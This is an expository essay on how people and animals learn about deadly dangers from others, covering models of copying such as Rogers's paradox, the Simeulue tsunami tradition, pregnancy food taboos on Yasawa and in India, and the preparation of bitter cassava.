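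Suppose a snerdwump has a fitness of 2 if it behaves correctly and 0 if it does not, so one that guesses averages 1. Finding out which behaviour is correct lowers fitness by 0.5, so individual learners have a fitness of 1.5. In each generation, the environment has a 10 per cent chance of being disturbed, after which either behaviour is equally likely to be correct.

The first copier has an expected fitness of 1.9, because everyone it could copy found the right behaviour a generation ago and there is a 90 per cent chance that the behaviour is still right. Natural selection therefore favours copying. As copiers spread, more of them copy other copiers, and their information gets older. A copier's fitness falls to about 1.82 when half the population copies and to 1.47 when 90 per cent do, which is below an individual learner's 1.5. The population settles where copiers and individual learners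 do equally well, with about 89 per cent copying. Average fitness is then 1.5, the same as if nobody copied.

The general formula comes from tracing each copied behaviour back to whoever first learned it. If *q* is the share of copiers, the chance that this happened *n* generations ago is *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup>(1 − *q*), and the chance that nothing has disturbed the environment since then is (1 − *u*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Adding up all the possibilities gives a copier's fitness as

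*w* + *b*(1 − *q*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *q*(1 − *u*)),

where *w* is the fitness of guessing and *b* is the benefit of being right. An individual learner's fitness is *w* + *b*(1 − *c*), where *c* is the cost of learning as a share of the benefit. This does not depend on *q*, so the spread of copying can't raise it. Since the two kinds end up equal, copying can't raise the average either.

An online tutorial, *Model 18*, reproduces the result with 10,000 simulated agents. Individual learners are right only half the time, and the environment changes in one generation out of ten. About 80 per cent of the agents end up copying, but average fitness remains close to what it would be if every agent learned individually.

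### When the price of learning is death

If finding out lowers fitness by 0.9 instead of 0.5, almost 99 per cent of the snerdwumps copy, and average fitness falls to 1.1. If it lowers fitness by 1, finding out is no better than guessing. Individual learning then disappears, and the copiers' information eventually becomes so old that they might as well guess too. So when learning is more dangerous, each individual has more reason to copy, but the information available to copy is worse.

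A fatal trial adds another difficulty, because Rogers's copiers learn only from the living and cannot copy an experimenter who has died. The group gains only if other people can learn from the death itself, as the watchers do in Lindström and colleagues' simulation. Nobody has to volunteer to take the risk, because children, strangers and hungry people make fatal mistakes anyway, and witnesses can learn from them without taking the same risk.

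Outdated information is also less of a problem for many deadly dangers than for snerdwumps. In Rogers's model, if the environment never changes, a copier gets the full benefit of the right behaviour as long as anyone learns individually. The death cap's poison stays the same from one generation to the next, but where the mushrooms grow and where people live can change. A mushroom-picking habit that was safe in California before the death cap arrived from Europe can be fatal there now, and so can a habit that a migrant brings from somewhere without death caps.

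McElreath's *Social learning and the maintenance of cultural variation* (2004) includes such movement in a model. In the model, copying helps only if not too many people move between places where different behaviours are right. Within that limit, people should copy more when learning for themselves takes more effort or risk, or is less accurate. McElreath gives dangerous plants and animals as a case where trial and error is dangerous but accurate, since someone who samples a mushroom can easily tell if it is harmless. The death cap is an exception because its symptoms come so late that trying it is both dangerous and an inaccurate test. The model predicts the most copying in such cases.

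### Boyd and Richerson's answer

In 1985, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proposed the *costly information hypothesis*, which holds that animals and people rely more on others when learning for themselves is hard or risky. They described a trade-off between one's own information, which is accurate but harder or riskier to get, and other people's, which is easier and safer to get but less reliable.

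Kendal and colleagues review an experiment in which single sticklebacks watched two shoals eating at separate feeders. The watchers could not see the food, only how often the other fish pecked at it. The experimenters then removed the shoals and the food and released the watcher. Nine-spined sticklebacks usually went to where the richer feeder had been, while three-spined sticklebacks showed no preference. Nine-spined sticklebacks have weaker defences against predators, so they risk more by visiting both feeders to compare them. The result fits the hypothesis that animals rely more on what others do when learning for themselves is dangerous, although the two species may differ in other ways that affect how they learn.

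The hypothesis explains why an individual would copy, but Rogers's result still holds if the only advantage of copying is that it spares the copier the effort and risk of learning alone. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) reply that copying raises average fitness when it also helps a group produce knowledge, and they describe three ways it can do so.

People can learn for themselves when that is easy and copy others when it is not. A hunter may happen to see how the colour and texture of ice relate to its stability on a windy day after a thaw. Most people never get such clear evidence, and without copying they would have to rely on whatever poor evidence they came across. In the models Boyd and colleagues describe, a group with copying does better than one without it, even though most people may end up copying most of the time. Deadly dangers fit this pattern well,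 because a person who happens to witness a death can learn at little risk what others could find out only by risking their lives.

Copying also lets small improvements accumulate. Someone who starts with a good bow and makes a small random change has about an even chance of improving it, and the next generation can begin with the better version. Improvements are harder to accumulate where a small change might kill the person who tries it.

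Finally, people can copy whoever is most successful without understanding why that person succeeds. They will also copy irrelevant details, such as the thickness of a bow that is better only because of how its owner attached the sinew. With deadly dangers, staying alive is a kind of success. Deffner and McElreath found that adding age groups to Rogers's model did not remove his result. But when the right behaviour helped people survive, it became more common than individual learning alone could make it. About 98 per cent of the population then copied, compared with 38 per cent when the right behaviour affected only how many children people had.

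A group that depends on copying can also lose what it knows. Boyd and colleagues describe an epidemic in the 1820s that apparently killed many of the older, more knowledgeable Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks and bows but did not know how to make them. The group went without both for about 40 years, until Inuit arrived from Baffin Island and reintroduced them.

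### How animals learn fear from each other

Animals can learn to fear something without getting hurt or seeing another animal get hurt. The psychologists Susan Mineka and Michael Cook studied rhesus monkeys that had grown up in captivity and were not afraid of snakes. In one experiment, six of these monkeys watched their parents, which had grown up in the wild, react with fear to snakes. Five of the six quickly became afraid too, and they were still afraid three months later. Mineka and Cook also found that observers showed more fear when the monkey they were watching was more afraid (cited in Griffin, 2004, *Social learning about predators*). The observers that were most afraid during training also tended to be the most afraid afterwards.

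The monkeys learned some fears more easily than others. Mineka and Cook edited videotapes so that a frightened monkey seemed to be reacting either to a toy snake or to flowers. Captive monkeys that saw these tapes came to fear snakes but not flowers. An inborn readiness like this protects monkeys from some false alarms, but it could also make them slow to learn about a danger their ancestors never met. Lindström and colleagues point out that people in rich countries often have phobias of snakes and spiders but seldom of cars or electric sockets, which endanger them more.

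The biologist Eberhard Curio and his colleagues found that blackbirds could teach each other to fear a harmless bird. They placed a box between two cages so that the blackbirds on either side saw different things. One saw a stuffed owl and gave alarm calls. The other heard the calls while looking at a stuffed honeyeater, an Australian bird that does not hunt blackbirds. The second blackbird later responded to the honeyeater as if it were a predator, and could then teach another bird to do the same. The fear passed along a chain of six birds, and those at the end had no way of telling that the first had been alarmed by an owl. Blackbirds could also learn to fear a plastic bottle, though less strongly.

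Some fish can learn about a predator from an injured fish they never see, even if that fish dies. Griffin recounts Karl von Frisch's discovery, published in 1938, that the skin of an injured fish releases chemicals that alarm other fish. Later experiments showed that fish learn to avoid an unfamiliar predator if they detect signs of it together with these chemicals.

### Simeulue and the tsunami of 2004

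On the Indonesian island of Simeulue, off the west coast of Sumatra, a warning lasted from one great tsunami to the next. The earthquake of 26 December 2004 began about 40 kilometres from the island's northern tip. *Smong* (McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues, 2006) reports that the tsunami that followed killed seven of the island's 78,128 people, about one in 11,000. Some counts are higher because they include deaths from earthquakes.

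The wave reached Langi, on the north coast, eight minutes after the shaking stopped. It was 10 to 15 metres above sea level when it came ashore, and it left only the concrete foundations of the houses. None of the roughly 800 villagers died, because they had already gone to higher ground. McAdoo and colleagues point out that even a modern warning system with a 15-minute response time would have been too late for them.

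The islanders knew what to do from stories about an earlier tsunami, on 4 January 1907. They call such a wave *smong*, which means the ocean coming onto the land. In their stories, the islanders tell of bodies in the tops of coconut trees and in hills several kilometres inland, and of up to 70 per cent of the population dying. Colonial records put the death toll on Simeulue at 1,818 or more. The advice passed on with the stories is to run to the hills if the sea draws back after a strong earthquake.

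*Reconstructing Society Through Memory* (2026), based on interviews with 35 people on the island, describes how families passed the story on. Older people had heard it from grandparents who survived 1907. One man remembered his parents and grandmother telling it as they rocked him to sleep in a cloth swing. Islanders also put the warning into songs and rhymes, and around the 1990s someone marked victims' graves with the year 1907. Before 2004, residents had built bamboo frames on a ridge near the village of Sineubuk for fleeing families to cover with a tarpaulin and shelter under.

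They also practised. A Cal Poly Humboldt (2024) account of a visit to the island describes people going uphill after every long earthquake, taking the children and pushing those who cannot walk in carts. Most of these trips prove unnecessary, but they take so little time and effort that they are well worth making. They also let children learn the rule by following it, long before they need it.

Jantang, on the mainland coast of Aceh province, had more time and suffered far more deaths.

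| | Langi, Simeulue | Jantang, mainland Aceh |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the epicentre | about 40 km | 225 km |
| Time from end of shaking to first wave | 8 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Population | about 800 | about 10,000 |
| Deaths | none | well over half, by some reports |

McAdoo and colleagues spoke to four survivors in Jantang, none of whom had connected an earthquake with the danger of a tsunami. Four is a small sample, and survivors may differ from those who died. But people who knew about tsunamis should have been more likely to survive, so that knowledge was probably no more common among the dead.

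The two places differed in more than the story. Simeulue has high ground close to many of its villages, and the waves on its more populous southern coast averaged about three metres. In Aceh, the army was fighting separatist rebels. People in Jantang heard bangs from the direction of the sea, took them for gunfire and stayed indoors, as they usually did during shooting. Even someone who recognized the signs of a tsunami might have been afraid to run into hills where the rebels were. We can't tell from the comparison how many islanders would have died without the story, but Langi's escape is hard to explain unless its people knew they had to leave at once.

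The experience of Almahdi, a Simeulue man who was away from the island in 2004, shows why the people around him needed to know the story too. According to PreventionWeb, he shouted "Smong! Smong! Run! Run!" but nobody near him knew the word. They looked at him as if he were mad, and many of them died within the hour.

Not everyone who heard the story was convinced. *Reconstructing Society Through Memory* describes a man from the nearby island of Nias who had moved to Simeulue and heard about smong from his neighbours. In 2004, when others ran to the hills, he went down to the shore to see whether the story was true. When he saw the wave, it was too late to reach high ground, so he climbed a coconut tree, survived the first wave and then ran. The authors suggest that he doubted the story because he had not learned it from his own family. The 1907 tsunami had also killed as many as 370 people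 on Nias, so a disaster does not guarantee that every family passes on a warning.

### Remembering what happens less than once in a lifetime

The islanders preserved the warning better than the history of the 1907 tsunami. In *Reassessment of the 1907 Sumatra "Tsunami Earthquake"*, Martin, Li and colleagues (2019) used old newspapers, official records and seismograms to show that two large earthquakes struck about 53 minutes apart. The first shook the ground weakly for a long time and caused the tsunami. The second caused the violent, damaging shaking on Nias. According to the Earth Observatory of Singapore's *The Legend that Saves Lives*, people merged the two earthquakes into one over the years. In its version of the story, people should run if the ground shakes violently and the sea withdraws.

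A rule to run only after violent shaking would probably have failed in 1907, in the disaster that gave rise to the story, because people could have stayed on the beach waiting for it. Martin and colleagues therefore warn against relying too heavily on the story. The danger depends on which version people follow. McAdoo and colleagues report that the advice is to run after significant shaking that lasts about a minute, and Cal Poly Humboldt also says the islanders respond to long earthquakes. A rule based on duration might have worked in 1907.

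People on Simeulue preserved a life-saving warning for 97 years without a government programme. That is short enough that some of those who fled in 2004 could have heard the story from a survivor, so it is weaker evidence that a warning can last between disasters 500 years apart. If each generation in a family had a 95 per cent chance of passing on the rule intact, the rule would have an 81 per cent chance of surviving four generations, but only a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20, or about 500 years. Families can improve these odds by correcting each other's mistakes, but not if they all make the same one, as the islanders seem to have done when they merged the two earthquakes.

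Researchers came to Simeulue because so many people there had survived. Other coasts may once have had similar stories that people forgot, or that gave the wrong advice, and nobody would have had the same reason to record them. So we can't tell much from this one success about how often such warnings last.

Even on Simeulue, the old ways of passing on the story may no longer be enough. Younger people told the interviewers that they had heard it from their families but came to believe it after seeing videos of the 2004 tsunami. The island's disaster agency now focuses its teaching on people born since then, some of whom have never met anyone who lived through it.

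## Taboos: prohibitions passed on without reasons

The people of Simeulue could say why they ran to the hills, but many inherited rules come with no reason, or with conflicting ones. On Yasawa Island in Fiji, nearly every mother says a pregnant woman must not eat moray eel. Some say it would give the baby smelly joints. Others don't know what would happen, because they have never known anyone to eat the forbidden fish while pregnant. The mothers may still be right to avoid the eel, which can carry a poison that harms a foetus.

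### Taboos, warnings, laws and tastes

Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, count a prohibition as a taboo even if people expect only social punishment for breaking it. In Science in Poland's *Taboos ‘protect communities’ from risk of disease, losses, and social conflict*, the psychologist Michał Misiak uses a stricter definition that requires a belief in magical, divine or metaphysical consequences. Women on Yasawa expected a pregnant woman who broke the food rules to face nothing worse than a scolding, so those rules are taboos only in the broader sense.

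A taboo forbids an act, and other people may punish someone who breaks it whether or not she believes the act is dangerous. A warning is only a claim about the world, so someone who disbelieves it can ignore it without breaking any rule. Laws also carry punishments, but a known authority makes them and can repeal them. Most taboos have no known author, so it is unclear who could end them.

Taboos differ from personal distastes, which nobody needs to enforce. In the first three months of pregnancy, many women on Yasawa find the smell of fish disgusting and avoid all fish. When asked how they had learned this disgust, the women looked at the interviewers as if they were crazy, but they readily answered the same question about taboo foods.

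### What a rule gains and loses without its reason

A taboo may start as a warning and later lose its reason. *The cognitive origin and cultural evolution of taboos in human societies* (2024) compares two Chinese household handbooks. One, from about 1568, says that puddles in front of the door bring misfortune and death to the family. The other, from about 1831, says only that there should be no puddles there. The paper also describes a village in south-west China whose people love home-made spirits but buy them from another village two kilometres away, because custom forbids making their own. In more than 40 interviews, most villagers could give no reason for the ban, but a 70-year-old man eventually said that someone had once tried making alcohol and died of a horrible illness soon afterwards.

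A rule is easier to remember and apply without its reason. Women on Yasawa call some of the forbidden animals *ika tava*, roughly "fish that must be sliced", because they are big enough to need cutting up with a bush knife. The local fish poison builds up in large predators, so size is a fair guide to danger, and a girl can follow the rule without knowing about the poison.

A rule with no stated reason is also harder to argue against, because it gives people no prediction to check. Someone who hears that moray eel causes smelly joints may meet a healthy child whose mother ate it and decide that the eel is safe, even though she has disproved only the stated reason, not the real danger.

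Punishment also makes doubters obey. In the notation used for the newcomer in the valley, suppose that a scolding amounts to a loss of *S*. A woman then gains by eating only if

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* > *S*.

Even if she is certain that the fish is harmless (*p* = 0), she will refuse it when *S* is greater than *B*. This deterrent is useful when the danger is real and falls mainly on someone else, such as a foetus, but it works equally well when the food is harmless.

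People who know only the rule cannot tell when it has stopped applying. If the old man's story is true, the villagers may be avoiding a danger that came from one badly made still, or the distiller may have died of something unrelated. The amount of poison in a species of reef fish varies from place to place and over time. A woman who moved to another island would have reason to ask about the local reef if she knew why her mother avoided barracuda, but not if she knew only that it was taboo.

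### Danger as a way to end an argument

In *Purity and Danger* (1966), the anthropologist Mary Douglas explained why people often believe that forbidden things are dangerous. People in every society sort the world into categories and share ideas about how to behave, but some things do not fit and some people do not conform. Calling these exceptions dangerous is, in Douglas's words, "one way of putting a subject above dispute," which protects the shared view from challenge.

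One of Douglas's examples is the belief that an adulterer's touch can make his neighbours or children ill. The belief gives a neighbour who would otherwise have thought the affair none of her business a reason to object, and the next illness in the street will seem to confirm it. It can have these effects even if adultery does not cause disease. Douglas explained the biblical ban on pork by the pig's awkward place among animals, since it has cloven hooves like cattle and sheep but does not chew the cud.

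Other researchers propose that taboos mark who belongs to a group. Misiak describes the Datoga, herders in Tanzania who did not raise pigs or take up eating pork from German colonists. They still believe that eating it brings bad luck and disease. He suggests that avoiding pork became part of their identity.

A taboo may also protect a shared resource. Misiak's team studied Mongolian nomads who believe that a local god takes revenge on people who pollute rivers. The nomads were much more eager to punish polluters from their own group than polluters from outside it. Misiak concludes that taboos keep order within a group, but this one could also keep the water clean.

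Some taboos seem to serve the privileged. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, hunters and older men eat the internal organs of hunted animals at a ritual that women may not watch or approach. Price (2026), in *Food Taboos in Archaeology*, quotes an account of James Cook's last Pacific voyage, according to which women were always "forbidden to eat certain kind of meats".

These functions can overlap or change. Some anthropologists think that people in the Middle East first avoided pigs because the animals needed too much water and shade, and that the avoidance later distinguished Israelites from their pork-eating enemies. Since a taboo can last for any of these reasons, its age alone does not show that the forbidden thing is harmful. Researchers have to compare what people forbid with what is dangerous to see whether the two match.

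### The fish taboos of Yasawa Island

Henrich and Henrich made this comparison in three villages on Yasawa, of 100 to 250 people each. The villagers grow yams and cassava and get most of their protein from reef fish, which can cause ciguatera poisoning. Microscopic organisms that live among seaweed produce the toxins, which build up along the food chain. Victims have diarrhoea, aching joints and tingling skin, and cool water can seem to burn them. Symptoms sometimes last for months. The toxins can also harm a foetus or reach a baby through breast milk.

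Nobody can recognize a poisonous fish without a laboratory test, and most fish of the risky species carry too little toxin to make anyone ill. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58 per cent remembered having fish poisoning at least once.

Interviewers asked mothers which of 17 foods were taboo. The list included three highly toxic kinds of fish (moray eel, barracuda and rock cod) and two moderately toxic animals (shark and sea turtle). Over 87 per cent of the mothers named each of these five as taboo in pregnancy. No other food reached 40 per cent, and fewer than 5 per cent named staples such as yams and cassava.

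The women still ate some kinds of fish. In the paper's supplement, *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for the evolution of Cultural adaptations*, Henrich and Henrich report that nobody who listed taboo foods from memory mentioned any of the seven kinds that local men speared most often. But the taboos did require a sacrifice, because villagers prize moray eel and turtle, and the forbidden kinds made up 17.3 per cent of the spear-fishing catch by weight. Other villagers still eat the forbidden kinds. This difference makes sense under the threshold rule, because a pregnant woman who eats a toxic fish may harm her baby as well as herself.

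The taboos on the less toxic animals were weaker during breastfeeding. The share of women naming shark fell from 87 to 52 per cent, and the share naming turtle from 90 to 30 per cent. Henrich and Henrich suggest that nursing mothers need more food or that the toxins are less dangerous to infants than to foetuses. They acknowledge that they thought of these explanations after seeing the results.

They also asked 75 women, who had been pregnant 269 times in all, when they had suffered fish poisoning.

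| Period of a woman's adult life | Average poisonings per year |
|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 0.070 |
| Whole of pregnancy | 0.043 |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 0.048 |
| Breastfeeding | 0.027 |

The rate was about 31 per cent lower in the last 28 weeks of pregnancy than at other times, and about 61 per cent lower during breastfeeding.

### How women learn the taboos

Most women learned the taboos from their families. Across the three villages, 77 per cent mentioned their mothers, 61 per cent their grandmothers and 37 per cent their mothers-in-law. Only 4 per cent mentioned direct experience, and all of these women had also learned from other people.

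In two of the villages, 31 per cent mentioned elders and 23 per cent mentioned *yalewa vuku*, "wise women" respected for their knowledge of medicinal plants, childbirth and child care. Henrich and Henrich argue that these women help keep the taboos accurate. If daughters learned only from their mothers, mistakes could accumulate in each family. A daughter who also listens to a knowledgeable older woman can correct what she learned at home.

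In the third village, Bukama, nobody mentioned wise women and only 8 per cent mentioned elders. A luxury resort there employed about three-quarters of the adults, and Henrich and Henrich suspect that earning money had replaced traditional knowledge as a source of respect. They predict that Bukama's taboos will gradually become less accurate. At the time of the study, though, the villages' taboos differed only on octopus, so accurate taboos could survive for at least some years without much help from wise women.

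The women had little direct evidence for the taboos. Sixty-eight per cent of mothers could describe a case or two in which a forbidden food had harmed a baby, but many told the same few stories with different details. Someone who relied only on those stories would have no reason to avoid rock cod, shark or red snapper, another toxic fish that most of the women avoid. Henrich and Henrich conclude that women usually learn the taboo first and hear the stories later.

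### Why some women avoid harmless foods

Between about 13 and 37 per cent of the women also named one or another of five foods that are safe to eat in pregnancy: octopus, porcupine fish (only if skilfully prepared), freshwater eel, land meat and spices.

Henrich and Henrich suggest that some women extended the taboo on moray eel to freshwater eel because the animals seemed similar. If so, those women should have been less sure of the local rules in general. Women who named freshwater eel did agree with the majority less often about the other foods, 87 per cent of the time compared with 93 per cent for women who did not. Women who named porcupine fish, perhaps because it resembles the more dangerous puffer fish, showed a similar pattern.

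The taboo on octopus is a small test of Douglas's theory. When interviewers asked 140 adults what kind of creature octopus and squid were, 44 per cent said fish, 39 per cent chose another class of animal and 15 per cent did not know. An animal that is hard to classify may be easy to forbid, as Douglas would expect, and 37 per cent of women named octopus as taboo in pregnancy. But over 90 per cent of adults agreed that shark, rock cod and moray eel were fish, and the taboos on those were much stronger. Being hard to classify might therefore explain the minor taboo on octopus, but not the main taboos.

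Privilege does not explain the taboos well either. If other villagers had invented them to keep the best food for themselves, beef would have been an obvious choice, since every woman who craved meat wanted it. About a fifth of the women said land meat was taboo, but all of them meant pork, and only one also mentioned beef.

Henrich and Henrich propose that people learn especially easily to avoid meat in general, because it can carry parasites and germs. The taboo on spices may have a more practical basis, as some mothers said that eating spices upset nursing babies.

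### Did the taboos prevent poisoning?

The close match between the taboos and the toxic animals is good evidence that the taboos track danger. If the women had forbidden five of the 17 foods at random, the chance of choosing exactly these five would have been 1 in 6,188. That figure overstates the case, because a single rule against large sea animals would cover most of them, though such a rule would still be useful.

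The poisoning rates are weaker evidence, partly because they depend on memory. A woman might remember a poisoning better if it happened during pregnancy, when it would have been especially frightening, and this would make the taboos look less effective than they were. She might also be reluctant to report a poisoning that suggested she had eaten forbidden fish, which would make them look more effective.

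The number of poisonings was also small. The last 28 weeks of 269 pregnancies add up to about 145 years. If the average rates hold for the women as a group, they had about seven poisonings in that time rather than the ten expected at their usual rate, so the evidence for protection in late pregnancy is a difference of about three poisonings. The evidence for breastfeeding is stronger, with nine or ten poisonings rather than the expected 25 or so.

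Henrich and Henrich found that the differences were statistically significant, but their test is unreliable for events this rare. It compares each woman's rate in pregnancy with her own rate at other times. Even with no protection, a woman with a 7 per cent yearly risk of poisoning would have about an 87 per cent chance of avoiding it during the later parts of all her pregnancies. Most women who had ever had fish poisoning would therefore seem safer in pregnancy, because they spent so little of their lives pregnant.

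Henrich and Henrich also had no group of women who ignored the taboos, so they had to compare the same women at different times. But pregnancy changes more than the taboos a woman follows. Nausea makes many women avoid fish in the first three months, though it cannot easily explain lower rates of fish poisoning in the last 28 weeks or during breastfeeding.

A more serious alternative explanation is that the women ate less fish of every kind. The rates are per year, not per fish eaten, so a woman who ate 31 per cent less fish would have about 31 per cent fewer poisonings, whichever species she avoided. Nursing mothers often reported craving fish, which makes this explanation less likely, but cravings do not show how much they ate.

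The poisoning rate was lower during breastfeeding, even though the taboos were weaker then. This may be because women are more sensitive to the toxins in pregnancy. The taboos that weakened most, those on shark and turtle, also seem to have mattered least. When 43 villagers named the fish that had caused their latest poisoning, none blamed shark or turtle.

Henrich and Henrich say their findings do not decisively show that the taboos reduce poisoning. The rates also measure illness in mothers, not harm to babies. A better test would record what women eat, measure the toxins in it and follow their children's health.

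### Pregnancy taboos in India

Placek, Madhivanan and Hagen (2017), in *Innate food aversions and culturally transmitted food taboos in pregnant women*, looked for similar protection by interviewing 102 pregnant women in Mysore district in south-west India. Of these, 72 came from farming villages and 30 were Jenu Kurubas, former hunter-gatherers whom the government had moved out of the forest. The women listed foods that disgusted them and foods they avoided because someone had told them to.

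These lists had little in common. The women reported 333 avoidances and only 156 aversions. Fifty-one women avoided papaya, more than any other food, but none listed it as disgusting. Forty-five of the 51 said that it could cause an abortion or otherwise harm the foetus. If papaya was dangerous, disgust would not have protected them from it, so they would have needed someone to tell them.

As on Yasawa, women learned mainly from their families. They learned 75.9 per cent of the avoidances from mothers, grandmothers and mothers-in-law, and only 1.4 per cent from doctors, nurses and health workers, although many women named these professionals as general sources of advice about diet. Placek and colleagues therefore found only mixed support for the idea that people turn to prestigious experts.

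The evidence of danger is much weaker than on Yasawa. Only three women knew anyone who had suffered a bad outcome after eating a particular food. Placek and colleagues say they have no evidence of harm from any of the avoided foods except papaya, which people in South and South-East Asia widely use to end pregnancies. That use shows that many people believe papaya can end a pregnancy, but not how much it takes.

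None of the women said they avoided a food to protect the environment or to show which group they belonged to. Placek and colleagues count this against those explanations, but it is weak evidence. Women on Yasawa seem to follow useful taboos without knowing the real reason for them, so women in India could also follow a taboo that marks group identity without knowing that it does.

### The fear of a difficult birth

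Maggiulli, Rufo and colleagues (2022), in *Food taboos during pregnancy*, collected 263 taboos and the reasons people gave for them from 32 studies around the world. In farming societies, 33.3 per cent of the taboos were meant to prevent a large baby or a difficult birth, compared with one taboo (1.4 per cent) in societies that farmed little or not at all.

Maggiulli and colleagues suggest that farming created a new danger in childbirth. Farmers eat more starch and sugar than hunter-gatherers do, which may lead to larger babies and more obstructed labour, in which the baby gets stuck. Obstructed labour is a major cause of death among mothers in parts of Africa and Asia, so it is reasonable to fear it.

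A taboo can be based on a reasonable fear and still be ineffective. People blame bananas, sugarcane and noodles for large babies, but they also blame eggs, fish and milk. Maggiulli and colleagues classified the reasons people gave but did not test whether the foods had those effects. They also left out taboos that people pass on without a stated reason.

For 38.8 per cent of the 263 taboos, people gave a reason that didn't involve a specific physical complication. Some said that a woman who ate armadillo would have a fearful child, or that eating large fish would give the baby a large, ugly mouth. The Yasawa case is a reason not to dismiss a taboo just because its explanation is fanciful, but a fanciful explanation isn't evidence for the taboo either.

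### A model of cannibalism

Misiak's claim that taboos protect communities draws partly on a mathematical model of cannibalism that he built with Petr Tureček. According to Science in Poland's *Cannibalism disappeared because it was too costly for human survival*, they found that populations that practise cannibalism for a long time decline because it spreads disease. Archaeology's *Mathematical Model Evaluates Risks of Cannibalism* (2026) explains that cannibalism is worthwhile only when people are extremely hungry and can obtain human flesh easily. As cannibalism becomes more common, the harm from infection outweighs the value of the food.

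Misiak concludes that societies that did not restrict cannibalism "simply did not survive". The model shows how that could have happened, but it would take historical evidence to show that it did. In the first half of the twentieth century, the Fore people of Papua New Guinea ate their dead at funerals, which spread a fatal brain disease called kuru. The disease took years to appear, and the Fore blamed sorcerers for it. They stopped mainly under pressure from colonial officials and missionaries, before any protective taboo had ended the practice.

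### How often taboos track danger

Nobody has tested a representative sample of taboos, so their overall accuracy is unknown. On Yasawa, when women named a food on the list as taboo in pregnancy, it was one of the five toxic animals at least three-quarters of the time. In Mysore, papaya accounts for 51 of the 333 avoidances, or about 15 per cent, and nobody has shown whether the other foods are harmful. The difference may come partly from how researchers chose what to study. Henrich and Henrich already suspected that fish poisoning was a problem on Yasawa and put known toxic species on their list.

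The foods people most often forbid also raise doubts. Price points out that most food taboos concern meat, although fresh meat is rarely poisonous and many plants and fungi are. Animal products account for 57.4 per cent of the taboos that Maggiulli and colleagues collected. Germs and parasites could explain some of this, but in Mysore, women more exposed to disease were no more likely to avoid meat.

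Obeying a taboo against safe food may harm many pregnant women. Chakona and Shackleton (2019), in *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences*, found that 37 per cent of 224 women in the Eastern Cape of South Africa followed at least one food practice based on local taboos or beliefs. The foods they most often avoided included meat, fish, beans and eggs. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* reports that 56 per cent of pregnant women there followed food taboos. *Food taboo practices and associated factors among pregnant women in Ethiopia*, a review of 16 studies, includes among the forbidden foods milk, which some people believe sticks to the baby's head.

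A pregnant woman on Yasawa who gives up moray eel can eat many reef fish that nobody forbids, but a woman who gives up milk, eggs and meat may have nothing as nourishing to replace them. The second woman needs stronger evidence of danger before she obeys, because poor nutrition can also harm her baby.

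## Whether safe food preparation depended on blind copying

Preparing bitter cassava safely is harder than following a taboo on moray eel, which only requires a woman to avoid one food. People who live on bitter cassava eat a root every day that contains enough cyanide to kill them unless they prepare it properly, which can take days. Writers on cultural evolution often use cassava as their best evidence that people do well to follow practices they cannot explain. The case shows that cooks may not know what keeps their families healthy, but it is weaker evidence that they copied blindly, because many had other reasons for preparing cassava as they did.

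### How cassava becomes safe

Cassava, or manioc, comes from Amazonia, where people probably domesticated it more than 8,000 years ago. It is now a staple for more than 750 million people. According to McKey, Cavagnaro and colleagues (2010), in *Chemical ecology in coupled human and natural systems*, it is the only staple crop that can kill people who prepare it wrongly. Depending on the variety, a kilogram of root contains from under 10 to over 500 milligrams of potential cyanide. Researchers usually call roots below 100 milligrams per kilogram "sweet" and those above it "bitter". Sweet roots need only boiling or roasting.

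The cassava root stores most of its cyanide inside its cells in a compound called linamarin, which an enzyme in the cell walls can break down. Grating or crushing the root mixes the two and releases hydrogen cyanide, which water can carry away and heat can drive off. But boiling a whole bitter root destroys the enzyme and leaves the linamarin intact, and bacteria in the eater's gut can then release the cyanide. Heat may therefore do little good unless the root is grated first. The review *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava* adds that the result depends on which steps people use, in what order and often for how long.

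A cook can't see any of this chemistry. Her recipe is an example of *causal opacity*, which means that people who follow a practice can't tell which of its steps matter or why.

The standard example comes from the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon. The blog The Scholar's Stage quotes Henrich's description of their method. Women scrape the roots, grate them and wash the pulp to separate it into fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of a woman's day.

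According to Mercier and Morin's *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, the anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide at successive stages of preparation and found that it fell at each one until very little was left. McKey and colleagues cite her estimate that Amazonian methods typically remove 97 to 99 per cent of the poison.

In measurements of two Brazilian flours, some preparation steps removed much more cyanide than others. In one flour, grinding lowered the cyanide only from 160 to 149 milligrams per kilogram, while pressing lowered it to 68 and roasting to 5. Makers of the other flour first soak the roots, which contained 321 milligrams per kilogram at the start, 297 after one day and 64 after four. A cook who soaked the roots for one day instead of four would have left most of the poison in them and could not have told by looking.

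### The mother who saves time

Henrich asks readers to imagine a Tukanoan mother who wants to spend less time preparing cassava. She decides that the work is meant to remove the bitter taste. She tries leaving out some steps and finds that a much shorter method removes it just as well. Her family eats the cassava for years without obvious harm. Eventually they develop goitre or nerve damage, and nobody connects the illness with a change she made so long ago.

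She could not have learned the danger by watching her neighbours either. Their method works, so she would rarely, if ever, have seen anyone with cyanide poisoning. Henrich concludes that in such cases people do better to trust inherited practices than their own intuitions and experience, and that natural selection has favoured people who often do so. The philosophers Neil Levy and Mark Alfano have since used cases like this to defend deference to tradition.

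The argument for blind copying depends on both how the cassava tastes and when the illness appears. The mother could taste whether her cassava was safe if the bitterness lasted as long as the danger, and she could learn from one bad meal if the illness came within hours.

Henrich may overstate how easily a mother who only boiled high-cyanide roots could be fooled. He writes that boiling removes or reduces their bitter taste and prevents the vomiting and diarrhoea of sudden poisoning, so everything would seem fine. But McKey and colleagues report that simple cooking does not reduce the risk of poisoning from such roots. If they are right, she might discover her mistake the same day. Henrich's argument works better for a shortcut that removes enough cyanide to prevent sudden illness but leaves enough to do harm over the years.

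The mother in Henrich's account is also imaginary. He describes no real Tukanoan family that skipped the two days of resting and later fell ill, so his account does not show that the last small amount of cyanide would have harmed anyone.

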